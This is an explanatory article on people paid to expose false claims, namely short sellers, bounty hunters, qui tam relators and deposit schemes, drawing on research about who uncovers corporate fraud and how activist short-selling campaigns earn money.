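# Short sellers, bounties and other rewards for exposing false claims

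## How a reward for finding falsehood works

A paid adversary is a person or firm that earns money by showing that someone else's claim is false. The claim may be a company's accounts, an invoice to a government, a result in a scientific paper or a software maker's assurance that its product is secure. Paid adversaries include investors who bet against a company's shares and then publish their evidence, employees who sue their employer on the government's behalf, and programmers who report security flaws for a prize. They work alongside official checkers, meaning the auditors, regulators and journal reviewers who have a duty to check. Sometimes paid adversaries find the problem first. Short sellers disputed the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before its collapse in 2020.

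### Why too little checking happens

Checking a claim costs the checker money, but everyone who relies on the claim shares the benefit. Suppose a company is about to sell bonds based on false accounts. Ten thousand buyers stand to lose $500 each, or $5 million in all, and a $100,000 investigation would show that the accounts are false. The buyers as a group should pay for it, but no single buyer will spend $100,000 to save $500, so each does best to wait for somebody else to pay.

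Checking claims is subject to what economists call the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two forms of it. In one, some people contribute and the rest benefit. In the other, nobody contributes and the good is never produced. Checking is especially prone to the second, because accounts that nobody has examined look just like sound ones.

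A checker who can trade on a discovery can partly escape this problem. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models the limits of this solution. Traders in the model can pay a fixed cost to learn something about a risky asset's return. Those who pay buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad. Their orders move the price, so traders who paid nothing can infer the news from it. As more traders pay, the price reflects more of the information, and paying gives less of an advantage. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well after accounting for the cost of the information.

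In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders pay for information only because the asset's supply varies at random. This noise means that traders who did not pay cannot be sure whether news or a change in supply moved the price. Without it, the price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so nobody would pay to learn anything. But if nobody were informed, someone could profit by investigating, so the market could never settle. They conclude that a working market has "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices must stay somewhat wrong because otherwise the people who correct them would earn nothing.

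The other way to avoid free-riding is to fund the checker without collecting money from the beneficiaries. Landes and Posner (1974) point out in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that free-riding arises when potential victims have to hire the enforcers, because people who pay nothing get the same protection, but not when the enforcer's income is the fine that the offender pays. A reward for proof works the same way, so the checker no longer needs contributions from ten thousand bond buyers.

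Rivals can still take the checker's work. Landes and Posner describe an enforcer who spends months on an investigation, only for a competitor to hear of it and file suit first. Any scheme has to prevent this without giving the whole reward to whoever files first, since people would then file bare accusations against large companies and wait for someone with investigative skill to buy them out.

### Paying for the check or for the finding

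An official checker normally earns the same fee whatever it finds. US rules require this for the auditors of listed companies. In a letter to the accountants' professional body, the Office of the Chief Accountant (2004) at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, restated that an auditor loses its independence if its fee depends on the "finding or result" of its work. One example in the letter is an auditor that keeps 30% of whatever tax it saves its client, so both would profit from a larger saving.

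U.S. law requires each listed company to pay its auditor an amount set by the audit committee of the company's own board. With a flat fee, the auditor's pay for this year doesn't depend on what it finds. But a client who dislikes the result can hire a different auditor later, so the auditor's pay over several years may still depend on its findings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Independent technicians repeated the readings at plants under the ordinary system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, with many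 of the false readings just under it.

The researchers and the state regulator changed the terms for a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though Duflo and colleagues give non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

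Credit ratings provide similar but weaker evidence. Until 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did until it also began to charge issuers, and then the gap closed. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where it had more to gain, which were those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. But a higher rating is not necessarily false, because an agency that works for the issuer may also learn more from it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical study, attributes distorted ratings more to regulations that rely on ratings than to who pays for them.

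A paid adversary has the reverse bias. It earns nothing for confirming that a claim is true, so it has no reason to look where it expects to find nothing, and some reason to exaggerate what it does find. If it reports nothing, the claim may be sound, or the search may not have been worth the money. The Gujarat auditors' second-year pay avoided this problem because they earned as much for accurately reporting a clean plant as for accurately reporting a dirty one. But this required paying a second team to repeat the measurements.

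### Where the reward comes from

Four arrangements recur in finance, law and computing, and each draws its money from a different place.

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back, or "cover", at a lower price. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, an investor borrows a share, sells it for $60, buys it back at $40 and keeps the $20 difference, less fees. The reward comes from the fall in the price. If the price rises instead, there is no limit to how much the seller can lose.

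A bounty is a prize that a sponsor offers in advance, from its own budget, to anyone who reports a qualifying error or flaw. The idea is much older than software. Landes and Posner recount that Parliament and English towns paid for the capture and conviction of offenders for centuries, when England had no public prosecutors.

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Under the False Claims Act, a US statute against defrauding the federal government, the share is 15 to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30% if the relator continues alone, according to the U.S. Code. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days. No other private person may bring a related suit on the same facts, which protects the relator from later filers. Littler's *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports that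 a federal appeals court vacated a ruling in September 2026 that had held such suits unconstitutional.

A deposit is money that a party making a claim puts up in advance and forfeits if someone shows the claim to be false. For example, a seller of translations might deposit $1,000 for each translation, and a reader who proves a serious mistake would collect part of it. Because the reward comes out of the deposit, it can't exceed what the party making the claim agreed to risk.

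### When a search pays

Whatever the source of the money, a checker faces the same sum before starting. A search pays when

*p* × *R* > *C* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the checker finds a provable error, *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost of the research and *L* is the expected legal cost (the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the cost of fighting it). Similarly, in Landes and Posner's model of private enforcement, enforcers enter the business as long as fines bring in more than convictions cost, until competition eliminates the profit.

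The chance *p* is the product of several chances. Suppose a researcher suspects that a company has reported sales it never made, and there is a 25% chance that the sales are false. If they are, the researcher has a 50% chance of finding the documents and then an 80% chance of convincing whoever decides on the reward. So *p* is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. With a reward of $2 million, the expected reward is $200,000. The research costs $120,000, and a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million to fight makes *L* $50,000, so the expected cost is $170,000. The search is therefore worth $30,000 on average.

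That margin is thin. If only one such company in five had false sales, *p* would drop to 8%, the expected reward would fall to $160,000 and the researcher would not search. (Computer scientists use the term "verifier's dilemma" for cases where honesty makes checking unprofitable.) A 10% chance of a lawsuit would also be enough to stop the search, as would a 50% chance that a rival would publish first. Ten searches like this one in a row would all find nothing about a third of the time, and a small firm may not survive that. Unless the reward grew with the harm from the false accounts, the researcher's decision would be the same whether investors might lose $5 million or $5 billion.

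Real checkers seldom publish their figures for this calculation, but the US short seller Hindenburg Research did. In January 2023 it accused the Indian conglomerate Adani Group of running "the largest con in corporate history", and its *Adani Update* (2024) repeats the claim. Adani denies the accusations. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Hindenburg put its gross revenue at about $4.1 million through an arrangement with one investor, plus some $31,000 from its own bet against Adani bonds. Adani's companies were then worth about $30 billion less than before the report. Hindenburg said that after paying for lawyers and a two-year investigation it "may come out ahead of breakeven", according to the news outlet KION.

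These are Hindenburg's own figures, and it had an interest in appearing to have earned little because India's securities regulator was then accusing it of misleading readers. In September 2025 the regulator found no evidence for one of Hindenburg's central allegations, that Adani had used hidden related-party deals to route funds into its listed companies. The decision did not clear the group of the other allegations (Fortune, 2025). Even a short seller that moves a share price may wait years for a ruling on whether it was right.

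Rewards can also be too large. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A $10,000 fine then deters as well as a $1,000 fine that every offender paid, and it saves the cost of catching the other nine. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine will spend up to $10,000 to catch an offender, so the saving disappears. Landes and Posner show that private enforcers of this kind search more than an ideal public agency would, though they add that actual public agencies may fall well short of the ideal.

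### What every scheme needs

A paid adversary first needs access to evidence. An employee can see invoices that an outsider usually cannot, and no reward makes up for a chance of success, *p*, that is close to zero. The technicians in Gujarat caught false readings because they could enter the same plants and sample the same chimneys and pipes.

The reward also needs a source of money that does not depend on the goodwill of the people who benefit. Each of the four has gaps. A short seller can earn nothing from exposing a company's false claim if the company has no traded securities, and a relator's share is worth little if the defendant is bankrupt.

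Someone trustworthy must then decide whether the error is real and the reward is due. This adjudicator may be a court, a panel or the bounty's sponsor. For a short seller, it is at first the other investors. Landes and Posner observe that an enforcer whose income depends on convictions also gains from convicting the innocent, and may invent or encourage an offence. They expect such frauds to be a poor investment, because evidence is easier to produce for the side that is telling the truth. This holds only if the adjudicator examines the evidence. *Rooking the State*, a study of government bounties, attributes cheating to officials who either could not observe how claimants got what they handed in or had little incentive to reject false claims.

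Finally, the checker must be independent of the party it checks. An offender who learns of an investigation can report himself, or have a friend do it, and collect the reward. In Landes and Posner's example, a thief who steals $10 at a time faces a $1,000 penalty and a one in a hundred chance of capture, so each theft costs him $10 on average. If he can always claim the reward just before his arrest, and has to give back only the $10, the average cost falls to ten cents. The False Claims Act guards against this by letting courts cut the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and by denying any share to one convicted for his role in it. It is harder to prevent an offender from buying the checker's silence, which benefits both whenever exposure would cost the offender more than it would pay the checker. A bounty hunter may openly depend on the party being checked, since the company that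 made the product often sets the prize, pays it and decides whether the flaw counts.

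## Who uncovers corporate fraud, and how much stays hidden

Auditors and the SEC together expose a minority of the large corporate frauds that come to light in the United States. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced 216 alleged frauds back to whoever first exposed them. Among those exposed by someone other than the company's management or board, auditors exposed about one in ten and the SEC one in fifteen. Employees, short sellers, stock analysts, journalists and industry regulators each exposed more.

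### Counting the detectors

Dyck and colleagues started from class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together. Law firms look for grounds to sue almost automatically when a large company's share price drops, so a serious fraud is unlikely to surface without a suit. The bigger risk is that many suits are baseless. Of 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004, 501 involved US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and some special types, such as disputes over how banks had allocated shares in new listings. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company probably could not have known its optimistic statements would prove wrong. The remaining 216 include Enron and WorldCom. These cases are still only allegations, because companies settle such suits before a verdict and rarely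 admit wrongdoing.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find whoever set off the scandal. They credit a news outlet only if its story doesn't attribute the information to anyone else. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off the Enron scandal, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower. At least two people coded each case independently, and the researchers coded every case again a year later. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests that they usually found the moment when investors learned of the problem.

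Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. This is how the other 152 divide:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Stock analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
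| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

These figures come from the article's October 2009 manuscript (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009). An earlier working paper with the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) has somewhat different figures, including 19% for employees and 14% for auditors.

### What short sellers know and do not publish

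The figure for short sellers is the least certain in the table. In the original coding, they exposed only five frauds, or 3.5% of the cases that outsiders revealed. But short sellers who expose a fraud have reasons to stay anonymous, because the company may sue them and other companies may stop talking to them. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back. They reassigned a case to short sellers if average short interest over the three months before the exposure was more than three standard deviations above the level of the year before. They reassigned 17 cases this way, ten of which they had previously credited to the company itself.

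Even the higher figure may be too low. A short seller with a small position would fall below the threshold, and one who passes a lead to a journalist may not be mentioned in the article. While *Fortune* was preparing its first critical story about Enron, the company's chairman complained that the magazine was relying on a source who would profit if the share price fell. On the other hand, heavy short selling shows only that people were betting against the company, not that they helped expose the fraud. The sample also ends in 2004, long before Hindenburg and similar firms began to publish.

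Short sellers often seem to suspect a fraud well before the public hears of it. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) found that abnormal short interest, meaning more short selling than expected, rose steadily in companies that had misstated their accounts over the 19 months before the misstatement became public, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. Where short selling was heavier, the misconduct was discovered sooner and the false accounts inflated the share price less.

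A count of who spoke first can miss people who already had a good idea of the truth. For 19 months other investors could see a somewhat lower price and perhaps a growing short position, but they could not tell from either which figures were false. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices also reveal only part of what informed traders know. Karpoff and Lou's results do not prove that the short selling caused the earlier discovery, since a clumsy fraud may both attract short sellers and be discovered quickly. And because they could study only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, their results are little help in estimating how often short sellers suspect honest companies.

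Most short sellers have little reason to say anything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* points out that most wait quietly for the price to fall, while activist short sellers publish their research to make it fall sooner.

### Access, money and reputation

Dyck and colleagues explain who exposes fraud in terms of what each group can learn and what it stands to gain. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while a short seller has to dig through financial reports and may find nothing.

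To measure this, they estimated how likely each type of detector was to expose a given fraud. A direct financial reward, which in their coding only short sellers and healthcare employees could expect, raised the probability by 23 percentage points. A possible career benefit raised it by 11.5 points. Lacking inside information lowered it by 15 points, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when they gave larger cases more weight, perhaps because a big enough fraud is worth the effort of investigating. The result for financial rewards depends on the 17 reassigned cases, since short sellers tied for last place in the original coding.

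Auditors have excellent access but poor incentives to expose fraud. Half of the 16 auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client around the time of the revelation, compared with about 15% when another outsider exposed the fraud and 5% among large companies generally. The auditors that exposed fraud also did not win significantly more new clients. Auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which, among other changes, moved the hiring of auditors from managers to independent directors. However, that 24% is only nine cases, and too many rules changed at once to tell which one mattered.

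Employees have the best access to information about fraud, but they usually suffer for exposing it. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Selling the information is also difficult. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, began to bet against its shares but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who paid him nothing, and to shareholders' lawyers, who gave him a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay. The main exception is fraud against the government, where an employee can bring a qui tam suit.

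Reputation was an incentive mainly for journalists in large cases. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 others in similar jobs at the same outlets. A year later, 18% of the 17 had moved to better jobs and none to worse ones. Among the others, 10% had moved to better jobs and 12% to worse ones. After three years, the two groups had been promoted about equally often, but 6% of the journalists who exposed frauds had moved to worse jobs, compared with 26% of the others. The sample is small, and good reporters may be better at both finding frauds and keeping their jobs.

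A scoop about a famous company is worth more to a reporter than one about an obscure company. This fits the table, where the media's share nearly doubles when cases are weighted by fines and settlements. It also means the prospect of fame gives reporters little reason to check smaller companies. Analysts who exposed frauds gained less. They were no more likely to be promoted afterwards, though they were less likely to drop off a list of top analysts within two years.

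### When the press finds it first

When the press reports an accounting fraud early, it is often repeating someone else's allegation. In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) searched thousands of publications for early reports of 263 accounting frauds, drawn from SEC enforcement releases between 1987 and 2002. The press had alleged 75 of them, or 29%, before the company or the SEC announced anything, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Reporters' own investigations accounted for just over 10% of the 263, and the other early reports passed on allegations from analysts, auditors and lawsuits.

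Share prices fell by 12.6% on average when a story contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated public allegations. In one case of original reporting, Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He rang the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while reporting strong results. Greenberg wrote five of the 75 early stories, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one.

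Miller found no evidence for the common suspicion that news outlets go easy on companies that buy advertising, as Talking Biz News reported in *Harvard prof* (2007). However, some of the frauds may have entered his sample because a journalist had written about them. An SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, according to CJR. Miller also had no count of how often reporters accused an honest company.

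Original reporting can lead to lawsuits as well as move the share price. In the 2000s it emerged that many companies had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) compares companies that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported for backdating with others whose option grants looked just as suspicious. Shareholders' lawyers were less likely to sue the companies that the newspaper had not named. They were also more likely to sue companies that it had discussed in detail, apparently because those articles contained new information. Private lawsuits may therefore depend on research by others, which would help explain why law firms were the first to expose only 3% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample.

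### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

These counts leave out frauds that never come to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how common those are, using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment, which is a change that affects similar groups differently and so lets researchers estimate its effect.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke late that year, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Nobody had expected this, so it could not have affected companies' earlier decisions to commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light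 between then and the end of 2003.

In either group, the share of companies with an exposed fraud equals the share that committed fraud multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that after the collapse all of their frauds came to light. The exposure rate among former Andersen clients is then the true rate of fraud, and the normal chance of detection, *d*, is

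*d* = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

For frauds that auditors helped to expose, the published figures imply 14 cases at the other companies (0.58%) and seven at former Andersen clients (1.98%), so *d* is 0.29. It is 0.34 for restatements (corrections to published accounts), 0.47 for shareholder class actions in general and 0.52 for SEC accounting cases. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33, which combines restatements with the frauds that auditors helped to expose, because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than, say, price-fixing. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 0.45. On this estimate, about two frauds in three stay hidden.

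In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing this by a detection rate of 0.33 gives the paper's headline figure, that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year. That detection rate is for accounting problems, but the class actions cover a broader class of fraud. Using the class actions' own rate of 0.47 would give about 7%, though Dyck and colleagues consider that rate too high because some of these frauds probably stayed hidden even at former Andersen clients. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies was engaged in fraud.

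The estimate would exaggerate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this, even in Texas, where Enron was based. They repeated the comparison for frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. Restatements and SEC cases were then about equally common in both groups. Class actions were still more common among former Andersen clients. That difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 53 cases in all, too few to rule out a real difference. A nervous new auditor might also insist on corrections that another auditor would have thought unnecessary, which would make normal detection look worse than it is.

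Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some frauds at former Andersen clients surely stayed hidden, partly because about a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who moved with them. Scrutiny also rose at other companies after Enron, so their exposure rate was probably higher than normal. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on hidden fraud. It is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies and the new auditors' findings were sound.

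With a 10% rate of fraud, a paid adversary has plenty to find, but searching companies at random would still lose money. The search in the earlier example was profitable only because the researcher already suspected the company. For a company picked at random, the expected reward would be about $80,000, less than half the expected cost. The researcher needs a reason to suspect a particular company before starting, such as an odd figure in its accounts or a tip from an employee.

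## How activist short sellers make money from research

Activist short sellers start their search with companies whose shares look too expensive. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, examined 351 reports on US-listed companies from 1996 to 2018. Compared with other listed companies, the targets had less debt and higher share prices relative to their assets, and more of them had recently gone public. About 39% had their headquarters abroad, compared with 13% of companies generally. A standard formula for spotting manipulated earnings flagged 28% of the targets and 16% of the rest, though neither this flag nor the other traits prove that a company is lying.

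### From suspicion to covering

The researcher starts with the company's own filings and looks for outside facts that contradict them. He or she may visit a factory to see whether it is running, interview former employees and customers, or compare reported exports with customs records. In Brendel and Ryans' sample, 55% of reports contained evidence from outside the company's SEC filings, often from private investigators or from foreign filings that are hard to obtain online. The average report raised nearly six issues, and 54% of reports alleged securities fraud. Short sellers may list many issues partly as a legal precaution, since a defence against a libel claim may need only some of them to be true.

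Before publishing, the seller borrows shares through a broker and sells them. The lender charges a fee, which rises when many people want to borrow the same shares. The lender can also usually demand the shares back at short notice. The broker holds collateral and asks for more if the share price goes up. A seller who cannot provide the extra collateral has to buy the shares back at once, even if the research is right.

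The seller then publishes the report and discloses the short position. Many sellers post reports on their own websites and spread them on social media, but hedge funds often use other channels. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) covers 323 campaigns by 53 funds between 1996 and 2019. The funds announced about a third of them in newspapers or on television and another quarter at investor conferences.

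Other investors then have to decide whether to believe the report, which can take weeks. In May 2002 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman accused Farmer Mac, a US company that finances farm loans, of setting aside too little money for bad loans. A month later another investor announced that his own research had led him to the same conclusion, and in July Ackman published two replies to the company's defence. Appel and Fos found similar follow-ups, from the fund, another investor, the company or a regulator, in nearly half of the campaigns they could track. Prices took 50 to 60 days to settle in those campaigns, compared with 20 to 30 days in the others.

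Finally the seller covers. Some do so within hours of publishing, while others hold on because they expect the price to keep falling.

### What one campaign earns

Suppose a seller borrows 100,000 shares and sells them at $50, for $5 million. The seller spends $200,000 on research and $100,000 on lawyers. The lender charges 6% a year, which comes to about $50,000 if the seller buys the shares back and returns them after two months. The table shows the result if the price falls to $44, and if it rises 30% to $65.

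| | Price falls to $44 | Price rises to $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the shares | +$600,000 | −$1,500,000 |
| Borrowing fee | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Research | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Legal costs | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Result | +$250,000 | −$1,850,000 |

One such loss wipes out the profit from seven successes. If these were the only two outcomes, the seller would have to succeed about 88% of the time to break even. Sellers can limit their losses by covering sooner, or by buying put options, which gain value when a share falls and can lose no more than their purchase price. But large losses still happen. One publisher in Brendel and Ryans' sample issued three reports, and over the next three months the targets' shares beat the market by an average of 249%.

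The price has to fall by 7% to cover the $350,000 in costs. A seller who shorted ten times as many shares would need a fall of less than 2%, because the research and legal work cost the same whatever the size of the position. An investigator with good evidence but little capital may therefore be unable to make a profit.

### Why publishing pays

Publishing shortens the time the seller must hold the position. If the seller in the example said nothing and the price took a year to reach $44, the borrowing fee would be $300,000 instead of $50,000, and the profit would be zero. A longer wait also makes it more likely that the price will rise before it falls. Savor and Gamboa Cavazos (2012) found that short sellers tend to close positions after losses, and that they lose money by doing so. Many evidently give up on bets that would later have paid off.

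*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) argues that small investors publish their research because they cannot sell enough borrowed shares to bring an inflated price down themselves, but can persuade existing shareholders to sell. The study covers 124 such campaigns in the US between 2006 and 2011. After the reports came out, more people looked up the companies' SEC filings, trading increased and existing shareholders sold. The targets lost $14.8 billion of market value, an average of about $120 million each.

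Hedge funds have more capital, but publicity seems to help them too. Appel and Fos compared hedge funds' public campaigns to large, unannounced increases in short interest. Share prices dropped sharply after a campaign but drifted down slowly after an unannounced increase. The drop was at least as large, about 11%, for campaigns that funds announced at conferences, whose organisers had set the dates in advance. This is evidence against the explanation that prices drop sharply because funds wait to publish until other bad news is due. Prices fell by 8% when a fund alleged a specific problem and by 3% when it said only that the shares were too expensive, though the sample was too small to be confident of that difference.

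The seller gives the research away and earns money only on the borrowed shares. If the company in the example has 100 million shares, the fall from $50 to $44 cuts its market value by $600 million, and the seller gains $600,000 before costs, a thousandth of that amount. The reward therefore depends on how large a position the seller can afford, and only loosely on how much harm the false claim was doing.

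### How often the allegations hold up

Share prices usually stay down after a campaign. In Brendel and Ryans' sample, they fell by an average of 4% relative to the market in the three days around publication, by another 14% over the next three months and by 34% over roughly a year. Results varied widely, and about a quarter of targets did slightly better than the market in the year after the first few days. Appel and Fos found that prices fell by an average of 7% from 20 trading days before a hedge fund's announcement to 20 days after it, with the fall reaching 10% by day 100.

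Appel and Fos take the lack of a rebound as a sign that these funds were not spreading false rumours, because a price should recover once investors see through a rumour. But an unfair report can also do lasting harm if it scares off customers or lenders. XP, a Brazilian financial company, made this complaint when it sued the short seller Grizzly Research in July 2025. It claimed it lost $100 million because clients, investors and partners left, according to Diligent's *Shareholder Activism Annual Review 2026* (2026).

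Later events at the target companies are better evidence than the share price. Exchanges delisted 25% of the targets Brendel and Ryans studied, 15% restated their accounts, and the SEC brought accounting enforcement actions against 6%. The 25% figure overstates the difference between targets and similar companies, because delisting was common in both groups, at 1 to 3% a month for targets and 1 to 2% for similar companies. The difference is much clearer for SEC actions, which similar companies hardly ever faced. Every action against a target came after the short seller's report.

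Appel and Fos judged that later events had confirmed the allegations in 34% of campaigns, excluding those that alleged only that the shares were overpriced. Some of the judgments were close. Ackman called the nutrition company Herbalife a pyramid scheme in 2012, and it later paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the regulator did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted the campaign as a success. They also found that forced departures of chief executives rose by about four percentage points after a campaign, from 2.6% at comparable companies, and that lawsuits against targets became more common. Short sellers may cause some of this, or they may simply be good at choosing companies that are already in trouble.

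Probably at least 34% of the reports were true, and the share could be much higher, because an unconfirmed allegation may still be correct. Dyck and colleagues estimate that two in three accounting frauds stay hidden, so many true allegations may never be officially confirmed. But more than half of the reports in Brendel and Ryans' sample alleged fraud, and the SEC acted against only 6% of the companies. A reader who treated every such report as proof would often be relying on allegations that no authority had confirmed.

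The size of the first price drop is not a reliable guide either. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric (GE) of accounting fraud. GE's shares fell 11% that day and recovered after the company published a rebuttal, but in December 2020 GE agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges on related issues. Shares of companies that did not respond to a report showed no average price change in the first three days but fell 31% over the year, almost as much as shares of companies that did respond.

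None of the 351 companies simply confirmed the allegations, but Brendel and Ryans mention that Let's Gowex, which was outside their sample, did. The head of the wireless internet company confessed to false accounts almost immediately after a report by Gotham City Research in 2014, and the company went bankrupt.

Some short sellers seem to have a lasting skill at finding bad companies. Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers' Performance*, found that those who had picked companies that were later delisted tended to do so again, but found no such persistence in predicting returns. Skill at finding bad companies is apparently not enough to earn a steady income from them.

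### Who pays for the research

A seller who uses only personal capital keeps the whole gain and has no investors to answer to, but must pay for the investigation in advance and bear the entire loss if the price rises. Hedge funds can spread both the expense and the loss across their clients' money. In Appel and Fos's sample, a fund's size made little difference to whether it ran short campaigns, while experience of public fights mattered more. Funds that also buy stakes in companies and press for changes ran 78% of the campaigns, though they made up less than a quarter of all hedge funds. Appel and Fos suggest that such funds are used to hostility and mind it less.

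An investigator without much capital can instead show the research to a hedge fund before publishing and take a share of its trading profit. Hindenburg did this for its Adani report, and the arrangement produced almost all of the firm's revenue from that campaign. The fund supplies the capital and takes the trading risk. The report usually carries the investigator's name, so readers may not know that the fund exists. In June 2024 the SEC fined the hedge fund manager Anson for failing to disclose its work with short publishers, the first settlement in a wider review of such partnerships, according to Troutman Pepper's *SEC Charges Investment Advisor for Misleading Disclosures* (2024).

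A publisher that sells subscriptions doesn't need to trade. If 300 investors each paid $1,000 for a report, they would cover the research and legal costs in the example, and the publisher would earn the same whether the shares rose or fell. It could also earn money from a report that found a company sound. But a report is worth less to each subscriber when more people have it, because the first to trade move the price. The publisher therefore has to keep the report from everyone else for a while, which delays the warning to the public.

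### A newsroom with a fund

Hunterbrook, a US company that published its first investigation in April 2024, combines a newsroom with a hedge fund. Its reporters work from public material. A lawyer checks the source of every detail to make sure that none of it is inside information, and the newsroom then gives the article to the fund, Hunterbrook Capital, which can trade before publication. The article is free to read and discloses the fund's position. If the fund does well, the journalists receive part of the profit at the end of the year, according to New Yorker reporting that Roush (2024) quotes in *Is it a news organization, or a hedge fund?*

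The first investigation was into United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM), the largest US mortgage lender. UWM said that independent brokers compare dozens of lenders to find borrowers the best deal. Hunterbrook's analysis found $39 billion in loans from brokers who had sent UWM more than 99% of their business. The fund, which had known about the story for nearly two weeks, sold UWM's shares short and bought shares in its rival Rocket, which would offset some of the fund's losses on the short if mortgage companies in general did well.

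UWM's shares fell 4% within minutes of publication, recovered within half an hour and ended the day down 8.5%. But they had already dropped about 10% between the previous morning and publication, so it is hard to tell how much the article affected the price, as Nieman Lab's *A new kind of activist journalism* (2024) points out. UWM said the article was full of inaccuracies and that Hunterbrook was a hedge fund trying to manipulate the market.

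The case for this model is that investigative reporting is expensive and most of its financial value goes to people who did not produce it. A newspaper that exposes a fraud sells a few more subscriptions, while investors who react quickly to the story may make millions. Hunterbrook Media says it wants to capture that value and keep its articles free and without advertising. The model also reduces a paid adversary's bias towards finding fault, because the fund can buy shares as well as sell them short. For example, one reporter noticed that a long flight by the air taxi maker Joby had appeared in public flight logs and then vanished. He booked a room overlooking the hangar and photographed a new aircraft. The fund bought Joby's shares before the story ran and sold them after they rose.

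The fund gained 23% after fees in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 15% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Success from investing in biz journalism exposes* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that many of the fund's best positions were bets on rising prices. The return is good for the business, but nine months of returns are weak evidence of the articles' accuracy, and an unrelated announcement by Joby helped the trade.

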